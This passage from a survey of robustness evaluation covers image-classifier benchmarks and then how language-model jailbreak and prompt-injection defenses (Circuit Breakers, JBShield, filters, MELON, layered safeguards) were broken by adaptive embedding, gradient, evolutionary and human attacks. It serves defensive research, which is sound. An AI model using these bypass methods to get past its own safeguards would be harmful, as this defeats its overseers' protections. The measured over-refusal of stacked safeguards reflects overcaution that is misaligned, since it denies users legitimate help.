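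Researchers can fit their methods to a fixed test. AutoAttack searches for new image changes that fool each model, so it is much better than a stored set of altered pictures, but it uses the same search methods on every defense, and anyone can study them. Tramèr and colleagues insist that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed for a particular defense, and Croce and Hein themselves describe AutoAttack as a minimum test.

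RobustBench has some protection against this. The software flags results that may be unreliable, and the maintainers then run adaptive attacks and invite others to do the same. A separate column shows the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found. For the top model in 2021, that figure was 66.56%, compared with 66.58% from AutoAttack, and the gaps for the next two models were similarly small. These small gaps suggest that the leading models had not merely learned to resist AutoAttack, but the evidence is weak. The lower figures came from extra tests by the models' own authors, who had little reason to try as hard as a rival would.

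Researchers could also overfit to the test pictures. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so the standard error of a score near 66% is about half a percentage point, and the best of twenty equally good models would appear about 0.9 points better than it was. The top two models in 2021 were only 0.7 points apart. Chance matters less when two models are tested on the same pictures, but a lead that small is still weak evidence that the first model is better. Errors this small can't explain the rise from 47% in 2018 to today's top scores.

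Attack developers can overfit too. Croce and colleagues point out that researchers had tested new attacks so often on the same two defended models that some attacks may have become specialized to them. RobustBench gives attackers a wider range of targets by making over 80 models available for download. For example, *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) used the leaderboard's models to test automatically assembled combinations of attacks.

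### Where the scores stand in 2026

The best RobustBench scores reported in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) all belong to versions of MeanSparse, a method from 2024. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the best undefended model on unaltered pictures.

| Pictures and limit on the change | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per color value | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
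| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per color value | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per color value | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten, and ImageNet has larger and more varied pictures. On CIFAR-10 with the usual limit, the best model classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly but only 75.3% under AutoAttack, so the attack still fools it on about 18% of all pictures. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the records have stood for about two years. Progress may have become harder, or researchers may have moved on to language models.

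Bunzel compared all 186 models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones and found that papers on robustness rarely report the loss in clean accuracy, which is shown in the table's last column. The average gap to the best ordinary model ranged from 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points across the table's four rows. Much of this gap comes from comparing different designs. When Bunzel matched each defended model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points. Those figures are approximate, since about half of the matches were between designs that were only similar. Bunzel thinks researchers leave out the loss because they compare their models with earlier robust ones. A shared leaderboard can reinforce that habit, because the models on it have all lost clean accuracy already.

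### Why language models are harder to test

Researchers struggled to defend image classifiers even though the problem was unusually easy to measure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the corresponding problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Nasr and colleagues add that researchers working on language models have largely overlooked what image researchers learned about adaptive attacks.

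An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the change to the picture stays within a set limit and the classifier gives the wrong label. Success is harder to define for attacks on chatbots, because people often disagree about whether a paragraph is harmful. There is also no obvious limit to set on what the attacker types. Changes to pixels are limited because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog would not count as fooling the classifier, whereas a developer wants a chatbot to withhold certain information whatever the user types. Yet some inputs that produce harmful text are trivial, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage the user supplied, and researchers have no standard rule for excluding them.

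Searching for attacks is harder too. An attacker can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount and see whether the error rises, but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. Gradient methods therefore work poorly on text, and Rando and colleagues note that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. Researchers have no attack as easy to run and as dependable as AutoAttack to test every new defense.

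A defense that filters outputs in a similar way to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same cases the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two groups may test different systems under the same name.

Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that progress is slow because researchers have moved from toy problems to harder, real ones. Another is that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying pictures, because the model never has to produce the forbidden content in any context. They reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that a user can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see little improvement against the worst ones.

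Rando and colleagues' case is weaker for some prompt injections. If an attacker wants an assistant to send an email, a tester can check whether it sent one without relying on a judge's opinion. The range of possible attacks is still unlimited, but whether such an attack succeeded is as clear as whether a picture was mislabeled. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to advance the science look for more precisely defined problems, even artificial ones, but they accept that demonstrations on real systems are useful when the potential harm is clear.

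## Circuit Breakers and JBShield: defenses that act on a model's internal representations

Attackers can word a harmful request in many ways, which makes text-based defenses hard to test. Some researchers have therefore tried to act on what happens inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that change them. These vectors are the model's *internal representations*. Texts with related meanings tend to produce vectors that point in similar directions. If a harmful answer produces similar vectors however the user obtained it, a defense could recognize or disrupt it without anticipating every attack.

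Circuit Breakers (2024) and JBShield (2025) both defend a model by acting on its internal representations. Both papers reported attack success rates close to zero, and other researchers then broke both defenses.

### Training a model to derail its own harmful answers

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but if a jailbreak gets past the refusal, the model can go on to write the harmful answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed a training method called Representation Rerouting that makes the answer break down, usually into gibberish, once the model starts to produce harmful content.

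The method needs two sets of training text. The *circuit breaker set* contains harmful material, which Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored model. Because Llama-3-8B, one of the two models they defended, already refuses many harmful requests, its set also includes harmful answers without the requests, so that training affects what happens after a refusal fails. The *retain set* contains text that the model should handle as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless questions that sound dangerous. For Llama-3-8B, it also includes refusals, to preserve the model's ability to refuse.

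During training, Zou and colleagues compare the model with a frozen copy of the original. For a harmful text x, write r_old(x) for the original model's representation and r_new(x) for the new one. The *rerouting loss* is

L_s = max(0, cos(r_old(x), r_new(x))).

The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the loss is 1. If the old vector is (1, 0), a new vector of (0.6, 0.8) gives a loss of 0.6, and (0, 1) gives 0. A vector of (−0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of −0.6, but the cut-off sets its loss to 0. Training therefore stops turning the new vector away from the old one once the two are perpendicular.

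For text from the retain set, the *retain loss* is the distance between the old and new vectors:

L_r = ‖r_old(x) − r_new(x)‖.

The weights on the two losses change during training. At step t of T, the total loss is

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_s + α(t/2T) L_r,

where α is a constant. The rerouting loss has almost all the weight at first, and by the last step the two weights are equal. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

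Zou and colleagues argue that the method works against any attack, because the representation behind a harmful answer does not depend on how the attacker obtained it. This is true only if the training text covers the representations that harmful answers can pass through. Their experiments suggest that the choice of training text does limit the protection. When they trained on a single category of harm, the model was best protected against that category, and training on narrow categories such as cybercrime gave less protection against other harms than training on broad ones.

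### An average of 3.8%

Zou and colleagues tested the method on HarmBench, a benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues that combines harmful requests with a set of standard attacks. They reported these average attack success rates over ten tests:

| Model | Refusal training | Adversarial training | Representation Rerouting | Cygnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.1% | not tested | 3.8% | 0.8% |
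| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | not tested |

Cygnet is a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. It came from Gray Swan AI, where Zou and several coauthors worked.

The defense lowered scores on standard benchmarks of general ability by less than 1%. Zou and colleagues also measured refusals on 500 harmless requests from real users. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, which is still low but nearly three times as high.

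One of the ten tests used the plain request with no attack, which lowered the average for Llama-3-8B. The most successful attack on that model worked 9.6% of the time. Cygnet scored 7.9% on one test and zero on the other nine, for an average of 0.8%.

Zou and colleagues chose the defense's settings by testing them on stored attacks from HarmBench's validation set, and three of the team (Zou, Phan and Hendrycks) had helped create HarmBench. This is different from training on the test set, because a validation set exists for choosing settings, and they removed training samples that closely resembled HarmBench's standard requests. They also knew a lot about attacks. Three of them had helped invent GCG, a widely used automated attack that adds a string of characters to a request and adjusts the string step by step. But choosing settings on stored attacks can still overfit a defense to those attacks.

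Zou and colleagues did include a strong baseline, a small classifier trained to read the model's representations and stop the answer if it detected harmful content. On five of the tests, this *probe* cut the average attack success rate for Llama-3-8B from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for Representation Rerouting. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 14.3% with the probe and 11.2% with Representation Rerouting. Much of the benefit may therefore come from monitoring representations throughout the answer, whichever method the developer uses. They point out that the attacker in these tests did not know about the probe, which might do worse against an attacker who did.

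### Three changes to one attack

One of the ten tests was an *embedding attack*. Embeddings are the vectors that the model's first layer receives, one for each token. A normal user can only choose tokens, but someone with the model's weights can set the vectors to any values, including ones that match no real word. Zou and colleagues reported that this attack succeeded 15.7% of the time against the defended Mistral-7B and 9.6% against the defended Llama-3-8B.

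Those figures looked suspicious to Schwinn and Geisler, because the failure of an unlimited attack is one of the signs of a faulty search that Athalye and colleagues had listed for image classifiers. In July 2024, a month after the Circuit Breakers paper, Schwinn and Geisler reran the attack with three changes:

| Version of the embedding attack | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
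| New optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Several outputs scored for each request | 100% | 100% |

The original optimizer was very sensitive to its step size, so they replaced it with another. They also started the search from meaningful text instead of a meaningless string. Neither change required extra computation or tuning. They collected 20 outputs at different points in each attack and counted the attack as a success if any output was harmful.

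The third change makes the test easier for the attacker, since each extra output is another chance to succeed, so the increase from 15.7% to 57.2% is clearer evidence that the original search was weak. Scoring 20 outputs is still reasonable, because this attacker has the weights and can generate as many answers as they like. Judge error does not seem to explain the results. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 outputs for each model and found only one that the judge had wrongly counted as harmful, and other outputs for that request were harmful. Among 20 outputs that the judge had counted as failures, three were successes.

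Both papers describe the embedding attack as unrealistically strong, although Schwinn and Geisler say this only of proprietary models, whose users can't edit embeddings. Anyone can edit them in an open-weight model, and Zou and colleagues had released their model's weights. Someone with the weights could also retrain the model, but the ten tests didn't include this. The attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers: Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and an earlier Mistral-7B. So the defense was no worse than others on this test, but it provided no measurable protection.

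Zou and colleagues made the re-evaluation easier by releasing their code and trained models, and Schwinn and Geisler thank them for their help. Researchers guarding a record score would be unlikely to do this. But two outsiders raised the attack's success rate from 9.6% to 51.7% with simple changes on a first attempt, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why the original test missed those changes. The developers had less reason than outsiders to keep improving an attack that already seemed to fail.

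### Human testers with half an hour each

Zou and colleagues said they had focused on single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message. Real users can reply, rephrase and build up to a request gradually. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four defended versions of Llama-3-8B against multi-turn attacks by experienced testers at the company Scale AI, who used a chat interface.

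The testers worked on 240 HarmBench requests. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request and could not see inside the model. If the first tester got only a partial answer, a second started from scratch, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. An attack counted as a success only if a human reviewer and a language-model judge both judged the answer harmful.

| Defense | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers |
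|---|---|---|
| Representation Rerouting | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Cygnet | 0% (from Zou and colleagues) | 70.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 68.3% | 87.9% |

Latent adversarial training is adversarial training that alters the model's internal representations. DeRTa teaches a model to refuse even partway through a harmful answer.

The automated results largely confirm what Zou and colleagues had reported for Representation Rerouting. GCG succeeded 2.9% of the time in these tests, compared with 2.5% in the original paper. PAIR, in which one language model writes jailbreaks for another, succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 7.5% in the original. But the original rates for these attacks were a poor guide to what a person could do.

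The published averages were also a poor guide to which defense was better. They favored Cygnet, which beat plain Representation Rerouting on automated attacks, but human testers broke Cygnet more often.

Testers' comments in an optional survey suggest why rerouting sometimes failed. Several said that the model seemed to break down at particular words, and that they could often get an answer by using other words for the same subject. If so, training tied the circuit breaker partly to vocabulary, and a harmful answer does not always have the same internal representation. One tester also complained that the defense could ruin legitimate conversations near a sensitive topic, a problem that the 6.2% refusal rate may understate. All of these comments are impressions rather than measurements.

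Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly. The human testers could take several turns and choose how varied the replies were, and sometimes a second or third person was involved. More than 91% of their successful attacks took more than one turn, but the experiment can't show whether extra turns, human ingenuity or extra attempts mattered most. Cygnet's two figures may also have been measured with different system messages. Li and colleagues didn't count answers that testers got from Cygnet after its circuit breaker tripped, which would have raised the testers' success rate against it to 77.5%.

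The results also lack a baseline for human attacks on the undefended Llama-3-8B, so we cannot tell how much harder the defenses made the model to break. If people could break the undefended model on 95% of requests, a rate of 51.7% would be a real improvement.

Cost is a good explanation for why Zou and colleagues had not run a test like this. Li and colleagues say that human testing is orders of magnitude more expensive than automated attacks, and they suggest that this may be why most developers use only automated attacks. Gray Swan gave permission for the tests on Cygnet, and Li and colleagues sent their results to the developers of the defenses before publishing. Li and colleagues also thank Zou, Phan and Hendrycks for assistance and feedback. The two groups already had some connection, since Li and a co-author had also worked on HarmBench. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported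 a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers.

### JBShield: two signals and a rule that needs both

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues presented *JBShield* at USENIX Security, a major computer security conference, in 2025. The method looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's representations without changing its weights. They argue that the model still recognizes the request as harmful (the *toxic concept*), but the attack adds a second signal (the *jailbreak concept*) that makes it comply.

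To find the toxic concept, JBShield pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones and, within each pair, subtracts one prompt's last-token vector from the other's. A standard matrix method then finds the single direction, v_t, that best captures the differences. JBShield finds the jailbreak direction, v_j, in the same way, by comparing jailbreak prompts with plain harmful ones. For each concept, it uses the layer where the two kinds of prompt differ most.

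A new prompt x gets two scores:

s_t = cos(e(x) − b, v_t) and s_j = cos(e(x) − h, v_j),

where e(x) is the prompt's vector at the relevant layer, b is the average vector for harmless prompts and h the average for harmful ones. The detector flags the prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. A plain harmful request should trigger only the toxic concept, and the model can refuse it unaided. When the detector flags a jailbreak, a second component adds the toxic direction to the model's representations and subtracts the jailbreak direction, so that the model writes a safe answer itself.

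Zhang and colleagues tested five open-weight models against nine attacks. The detector was right 95% of the time on average, and the second component cut the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%. They needed only 30 jailbreak prompts to set up the defense. But those prompts came from the same attacks as the test prompts, and all the attacks ran with their default settings. The results therefore mostly show how well JBShield detects attacks that were used to set it up.

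The evidence for JBShield's explanation is also uneven. To interpret each direction, JBShield lists the tokens closest to it. For plain harmful prompts, the toxic direction was close to "caution" and "warning", and for several attacks the jailbreak direction was close to "sure" or "yes". For GCG, however, the tokens closest to the jailbreak direction were mostly meaningless fragments, so it is less clear what the detector was picking up.

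### An attack designed for JBShield

Zhang and colleagues did try an adaptive attack, a version of GCG modified to weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept, and reported that it never succeeded against Llama-3-8B. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, could not check this directly because the original paper does not fully describe the modified attack and they found no public code for it. They instead developed their own attack and tested it on Llama-3-8B with 100 HarmBench requests.

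The first version of their attack only tried to stop the model from refusing, and JBShield caught almost all of its prompts. The second only tried to lower the detector's scores. Lowering the jailbreak score was easy but produced no harmful answers, while lowering the toxic score worked much better. The third combined the first version with an attack on the toxic score. The table shows each version's best result against the detector. The last column counts successes out of all 100 requests, including those for which the search produced no attack prompt.

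| Target of the attack | Attack prompts produced | Reported success rate | Successes per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| The toxic score | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| Both | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

Derya and Sunar calculate each attack's success rate by dividing by the number of attack prompts it produced, which makes the combined attack look slightly better than the one aimed at the toxic score alone. Out of all 100 requests, the two did equally well, so the combined attack was not clearly better than the simpler one at getting past the detector. JBShield still failed on nearly half of the requests under either attack.

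In every successful version, the prompts still triggered the jailbreak concept. They got through because the detector flags a prompt only when it detects both signals, so an attacker has to suppress only one. Derya and Sunar therefore consider the weakness structural. To check, they recalibrated JBShield with between 10 and 50 prompts of each kind and reran the attack each time, with success rates from 43.6% to 64.1%. The attack also succeeded on 48.4% of requests from JBShield's own test set, so the change of benchmark does not explain the failure.

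The second component stopped some of the attacks. With it in place, the combined attack succeeded 30.7% of the time, or up to 38.0% after recalibration. Zhang and colleagues say this component acts only on prompts the detector has flagged, in which case it would have done nothing here. Derya and Sunar say it responds to each concept separately, which is probably why it still helped.

### A replacement tested by its own developers

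Derya and Sunar then proposed a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification. It relies on the *refusal direction*, a direction in the model's representations that earlier research had linked to refusing. The detector measures how closely a prompt's vectors line up with this direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers. It then measures how far these numbers are from the usual pattern for harmless prompts and from the usual pattern for plain harmful ones:

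d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where f is the list of 15 numbers, μ is the average list for that kind of prompt, and Σ records how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. The detector flags a prompt that is too far from both patterns. An attacker can no longer escape by lowering a single score, and the developers need no examples of jailbreaks to set the detector up.

With a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the detector caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. With 1% false alarms, it caught 81%. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Derya and Sunar designed the detector after studying how these attacks appeared in the model's internal representations, and the attacks had been tuned to fool a different defense.

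On the nine standard attacks from the JBShield paper, the new detector matched or beat JBShield on six and did worse on three. It caught 58% of PAIR prompts, while JBShield caught 77%. On AutoDAN, another automated attack, it caught 72% and JBShield caught 97%. JBShield had the advantage of seeing examples of each attack beforehand. Even so, someone facing only standard attacks might reasonably prefer JBShield for some of them.

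Derya and Sunar also attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attempt succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. They explain that the attacker has conflicting goals, because stopping the model from refusing moves its representations away from the pattern of a harmless prompt. Their explanation is plausible, and their test is better than many developers run. But most of the searches used nearly all of their 600 steps, so a longer search might do better. Derya and Sunar tested only Llama-3-8B and did not try embedding attacks, which had already defeated similar detectors.

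The 7% comes from two attack designs by people who hoped the defense would hold. Their first attack on JBShield succeeded only 6.1% of the time, and if they had stopped there, JBShield would have looked about as robust as its replacement does now.

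## Twelve language-model defenses re-tested in October 2025

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defenses, including Circuit Breakers, with attacks tuned to each one. They broke all twelve, completely or substantially. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The study appeared at USENIX Security in 2026, and more than half of its fourteen authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

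Earlier in 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues had already bypassed all eight prompt-injection defenses they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. Nasr and colleagues also covered jailbreaks and a wider range of methods.

### Four kinds of defense

The twelve defenses fall into four families:

- *Prompting defenses* change the text that the model receives. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust and tells the model to concentrate on it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, so that the model doesn't lose sight of it. RPO, which is meant to stop jailbreaks, adds wording that its developers found by automated search against known attacks.
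- *Training defenses* change the model itself. StruQ and MetaSecAlign train it on examples of injected instructions so that it learns to ignore them. Circuit Breakers trains it to derail its own harmful answers.
- *Filters* are guardrails, which check the model's inputs or outputs. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Google's Model Armor is proprietary.
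- *Secret-knowledge defenses* rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. MELON runs an assistant twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request for a summary. If the assistant takes the same action both times, such as sending the same email, the instruction probably came from the material and not from the user.

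### Four ways of searching for an attack

Nasr and colleagues used existing types of attack. All their methods repeat the same loop: propose an attack, score how close it came to working, and use the most promising attempts to propose better ones. The methods differ in who or what proposes the attacks.

*Gradient search* uses the model's internal error signal to find attacks, as attacks on image classifiers do. The team used it only on RPO and considers it unreliable for text. *Reinforcement learning* trains an attacking language model by rewarding attempts that come closer to success. *Evolutionary search* keeps a pool of earlier attempts and has a language model rewrite the best of them, using up to 800 queries per case. In the fourth method, people try to break the defenses themselves.

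These methods need different levels of access. Gradient search requires the model's parameters. The reinforcement-learning attacker learned partly from the scores a model gives to possible outputs. The evolutionary search and the human testers worked mainly from what the assistant wrote and did, although the search also received the filter's verdict and confidence score when attacking a filter.

Automated attackers sometimes raised their score without succeeding, for example by exploiting a model's tendency to echo repeated text. The team therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

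### Scores before and after

The team tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an assistant handles jobs such as scheduling and email while reading material that may contain injected instructions. AgentDojo includes a fixed attack, which provides a static score to compare with the new search's result. The attack results come from 80 cases, and the last column shows how many AgentDojo tasks the assistant completed without an attack.

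| Defense | Family | Static or original result | Re-tested result | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| RPO | Prompting | – | 98% | – |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 3.8% | 100% | – |
| StruQ | Training | – | 100% | – |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% | 73% |
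| Protect AI Detector | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret knowledge | Near 0% missed | Bypassed in every case | – |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 0% | 89% | 58% |

Developers can add seven of these defenses to any model, and the table gives their results on Gemini 2.5 Pro. MetaSecAlign is a modified version of Llama-3.3-70B, and its developers reported the 2% figure. The original figure for Circuit Breakers is the average that Zou and colleagues reported for Llama-3-8B. A dash means the team did not run that defense on AgentDojo.

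Some of the defenses did little even against the fixed attack. Spotlighting reduced the attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 30% to 28%. Nasr and colleagues mention rates "as low as 1%" for the prompting defenses, but the 1% was for Spotlighting combined with MetaSecAlign, which had a rate of only 5% by itself. On GPT-5 Mini, the attack's success rate was 0% with no defense, so a defense tested only on that model would appear to stop the attack completely even if it had no effect.

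The new attacks should also be compared with their success rate on undefended models. Without a defense, the search succeeded in 75% of cases against GPT-5 Mini and in 96% to 100% against the other three models. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses made models no more robust. That fits the results for the other three models, but Spotlighting lowered the rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a large drop for 80 cases. The researchers expect that a bigger search would also break GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible but untested. PIGuard lowered the rate by 26 to 39 points, depending on the model. It also blocked a lot of legitimate work, and with PIGuard the assistant built on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

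On Llama-3.3-70B, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without being told anything about the defense, because some injections happened to work only in the run with the user's real request. With a full description of MELON, it succeeded 95% of the time. An attack on Data Sentinel has to avoid detection and also make the model do another task, so its success was measured by the model's accuracy on that task. The accuracy was over 80%, about the same as for an undefended model.

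### More than 500 people and 40 challenges

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat all 40 challenges, which used AgentDojo tasks and covered ten models and five defenses. They could see the assistant's reasoning and actions but weren't told the model's name or which defenses might be in place. Shorter attacks earned more points, which encouraged people to keep refining attacks that already worked.

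The contest and the evolutionary search had 29 scenarios in common. The participants collectively succeeded on all of them, the search on 69%, and the fixed attack on none.

The gap between the search's 69% and the participants' 100% exaggerates the advantage of human ingenuity. Hundreds of people could attempt each scenario and only one had to succeed, while the search ran once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, about two more scenarios than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A single run of the search was roughly as good as one committed participant, and much of the gap between the search and the whole group may come from the number of people trying.

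The contest also recorded the share of submissions that succeeded with and without each defense. With MELON, the share fell for five of the six models, from 11.1% to 0.4% in the most striking case. With PromptGuard, it rose for five of the six, in one case from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter that only blocks text should not make a model easier to attack, so the rise was probably due to differences in who entered each challenge and how much practice they had. The same differences could have affected MELON's results, although a fall that large is harder to explain this way.

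Nasr and colleagues recommend that researchers try to break their own defenses by hand, since those who built a defense know its weak points best. They also recommend releasing code and giving other people an easy way to send messages to the defended system.

### How a fixed set of attacks leads to overfitting

A model that has overfitted to its test items may still do fairly well on new items that resemble them. Overfitting is a bigger problem in security because attackers have no reason to send anything that resembles the old attacks. Nasr and colleagues say that defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

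A static test with many cases can also cover very few kinds of attack. AgentDojo's fixed attack wraps each malicious instruction in the same template, so 80 cases test 80 tasks but only one style of attack. A filter that recognizes the template could block all 80. Adding another thousand tasks would make the score more precise without making the test any harder. A larger test set would expose a variant that came out best of twenty by luck, but not a filter that only recognizes the template.

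He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, give a similar explanation for why high scores on static tests don't hold up under adaptive attacks. They found that existing defenses learn to recognize particular attack patterns without considering whether an embedded instruction is relevant to the user's task. This also explains why training on more old attacks may help so little. The developers of these defenses mostly used attacks prepared in advance, unlike the researchers who made adversarial training work for image classifiers.

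*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests defenses in stages, moving to a stronger attack only when a defense blocks the weaker ones. One defense, which cleans up the material before the model reads it, looked near-perfect after two stages. It let through a notable share of attacks only at the third and last stage, when the attacker knew about the defense and received feedback from it.

Competition for scores may have encouraged static testing even if nobody was hiding a weakness. AgentDojo comes only with static attacks, and a group that wants to compare its result with earlier papers has to run the same attacks. Nasr and colleagues attribute static testing more to the cost and poor quality of automated attacks on language models, but they did not measure competition.

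### Generic attacks and small budgets

Some developers use attacks that search for a weakness, but many run an existing method such as GCG unchanged. This can be a weak test even when it uses a lot of computing power. Standard GCG makes 256,000 queries (512 in each of 500 steps) to adjust a string of 20 tokens. The evolutionary search used at most 800 queries per case and broke most of the defenses it faced. It had the advantage of seeing how the defended system responded to earlier attempts and revising whole sentences.

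The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Against MELON on GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 71% of cases, and half of those successes took 110 queries or more. If the team had stopped after 100 queries, it would have reported a success rate of about 36% at most. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found the same effect on newer models. The most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but only 66% at the full budget.

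### Casual attackers, and a kind of defense left out

Nasr and colleagues warn readers not to rank the twelve defenses by their results. They generally tested each defense on its original benchmark, using the attack they thought most likely to work, so StruQ's 100% and PIGuard's 71% measure different things. Comparing defenses tested on the same model in AgentDojo is fairer.

The team assumed that the attacker has a lot of computing power, though few real attackers may go to such trouble. But on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the typical successful search needed only 14 to 46 queries, depending on the defense. The assumption probably matters more for the four defenses that the team attacked with reinforcement learning, because that involves training a model.

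A better objection is that many attackers don't search at all. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers and are useful as part of a broader defense. The results for the fixed attack give a rough idea of the benefit, since a casual attacker is likely to copy a known attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, both PIGuard and MELON cut the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to zero. With MELON, the assistant completed about a fifth fewer ordinary tasks, a smaller loss than with PIGuard. The protection may not last, because casual attackers can also copy a new attack once a skilled attacker has published it.

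The twelve defenses are not a random sample, and they exclude an important group, *plan-then-execute* defenses such as CaMeL. In these, the assistant decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted material, so an injected instruction usually can't add a new one. Nasr and colleagues left them out because their attack was bound to fail in most of the selected scenarios. They also say that such defenses suit only some tasks and make an assistant less useful. Five of the researchers had helped create CaMeL, so they had an interest in how it compared. But they did include Prompt Sandwiching, which their co-author Sander Schulhoff had described in 2024.

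### Whether several weak defenses make a strong one

Nasr and colleagues say that their attacks still got through combined filters, which developers might hope to rely on if any single defense can fail. In *STACK* (2025), an attack built to defeat a whole chain of safeguards succeeded on 71% of clearly harmful requests.

The case for combining defenses assumes that one layer will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, express this for two layers that see the same input:

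combined ASR = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that get past each layer, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each layer lets through 20% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, the pair lets through 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, it lets through 12%, and with a correlation of 1 the second layer adds nothing.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older model with weak safety training, using 100 harmful requests and a search that adapted its attacks to each safeguard. The attacks succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard and only 3% with a *guard model*, a safeguard built from a language model. A safeguard that compares the model's answers to several altered copies of a prompt reduced the rate to 65%. The other five made no clear difference.

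They then removed the guard model and combined the other six defenses. The combination failed on 57% of attempts, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. When they had attacked the six separately, all six had failed on the same 47% of attempts, so a developer might expect the combination to fail at that rate. Combining the defenses reduced failures by less than half as much as a developer would expect from the separate tests.

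Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between the layers, but some of it is probably due to chance in the search. Two runs against the undefended model did not succeed on exactly the same requests (correlation 0.62). With that correlation and the 74% success rate, the formula predicts that both runs would succeed on only about 67% of requests. Separate tests would therefore predict a 7-point improvement from two layers that do nothing. The four pairs of safeguards they tested fell 7 to 9 points short of prediction, close to what chance alone would produce. Either way, separate tests make the whole system look safer than it is, so developers need to attack it as a whole.

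Combining safeguards also made the system refuse more harmless requests. With all seven safeguards, attacks succeeded only 2% of the time, but the system refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 8 for the undefended model. The predicted number, based on testing the safeguards separately, was 60. The harmless requests were counterparts of the harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

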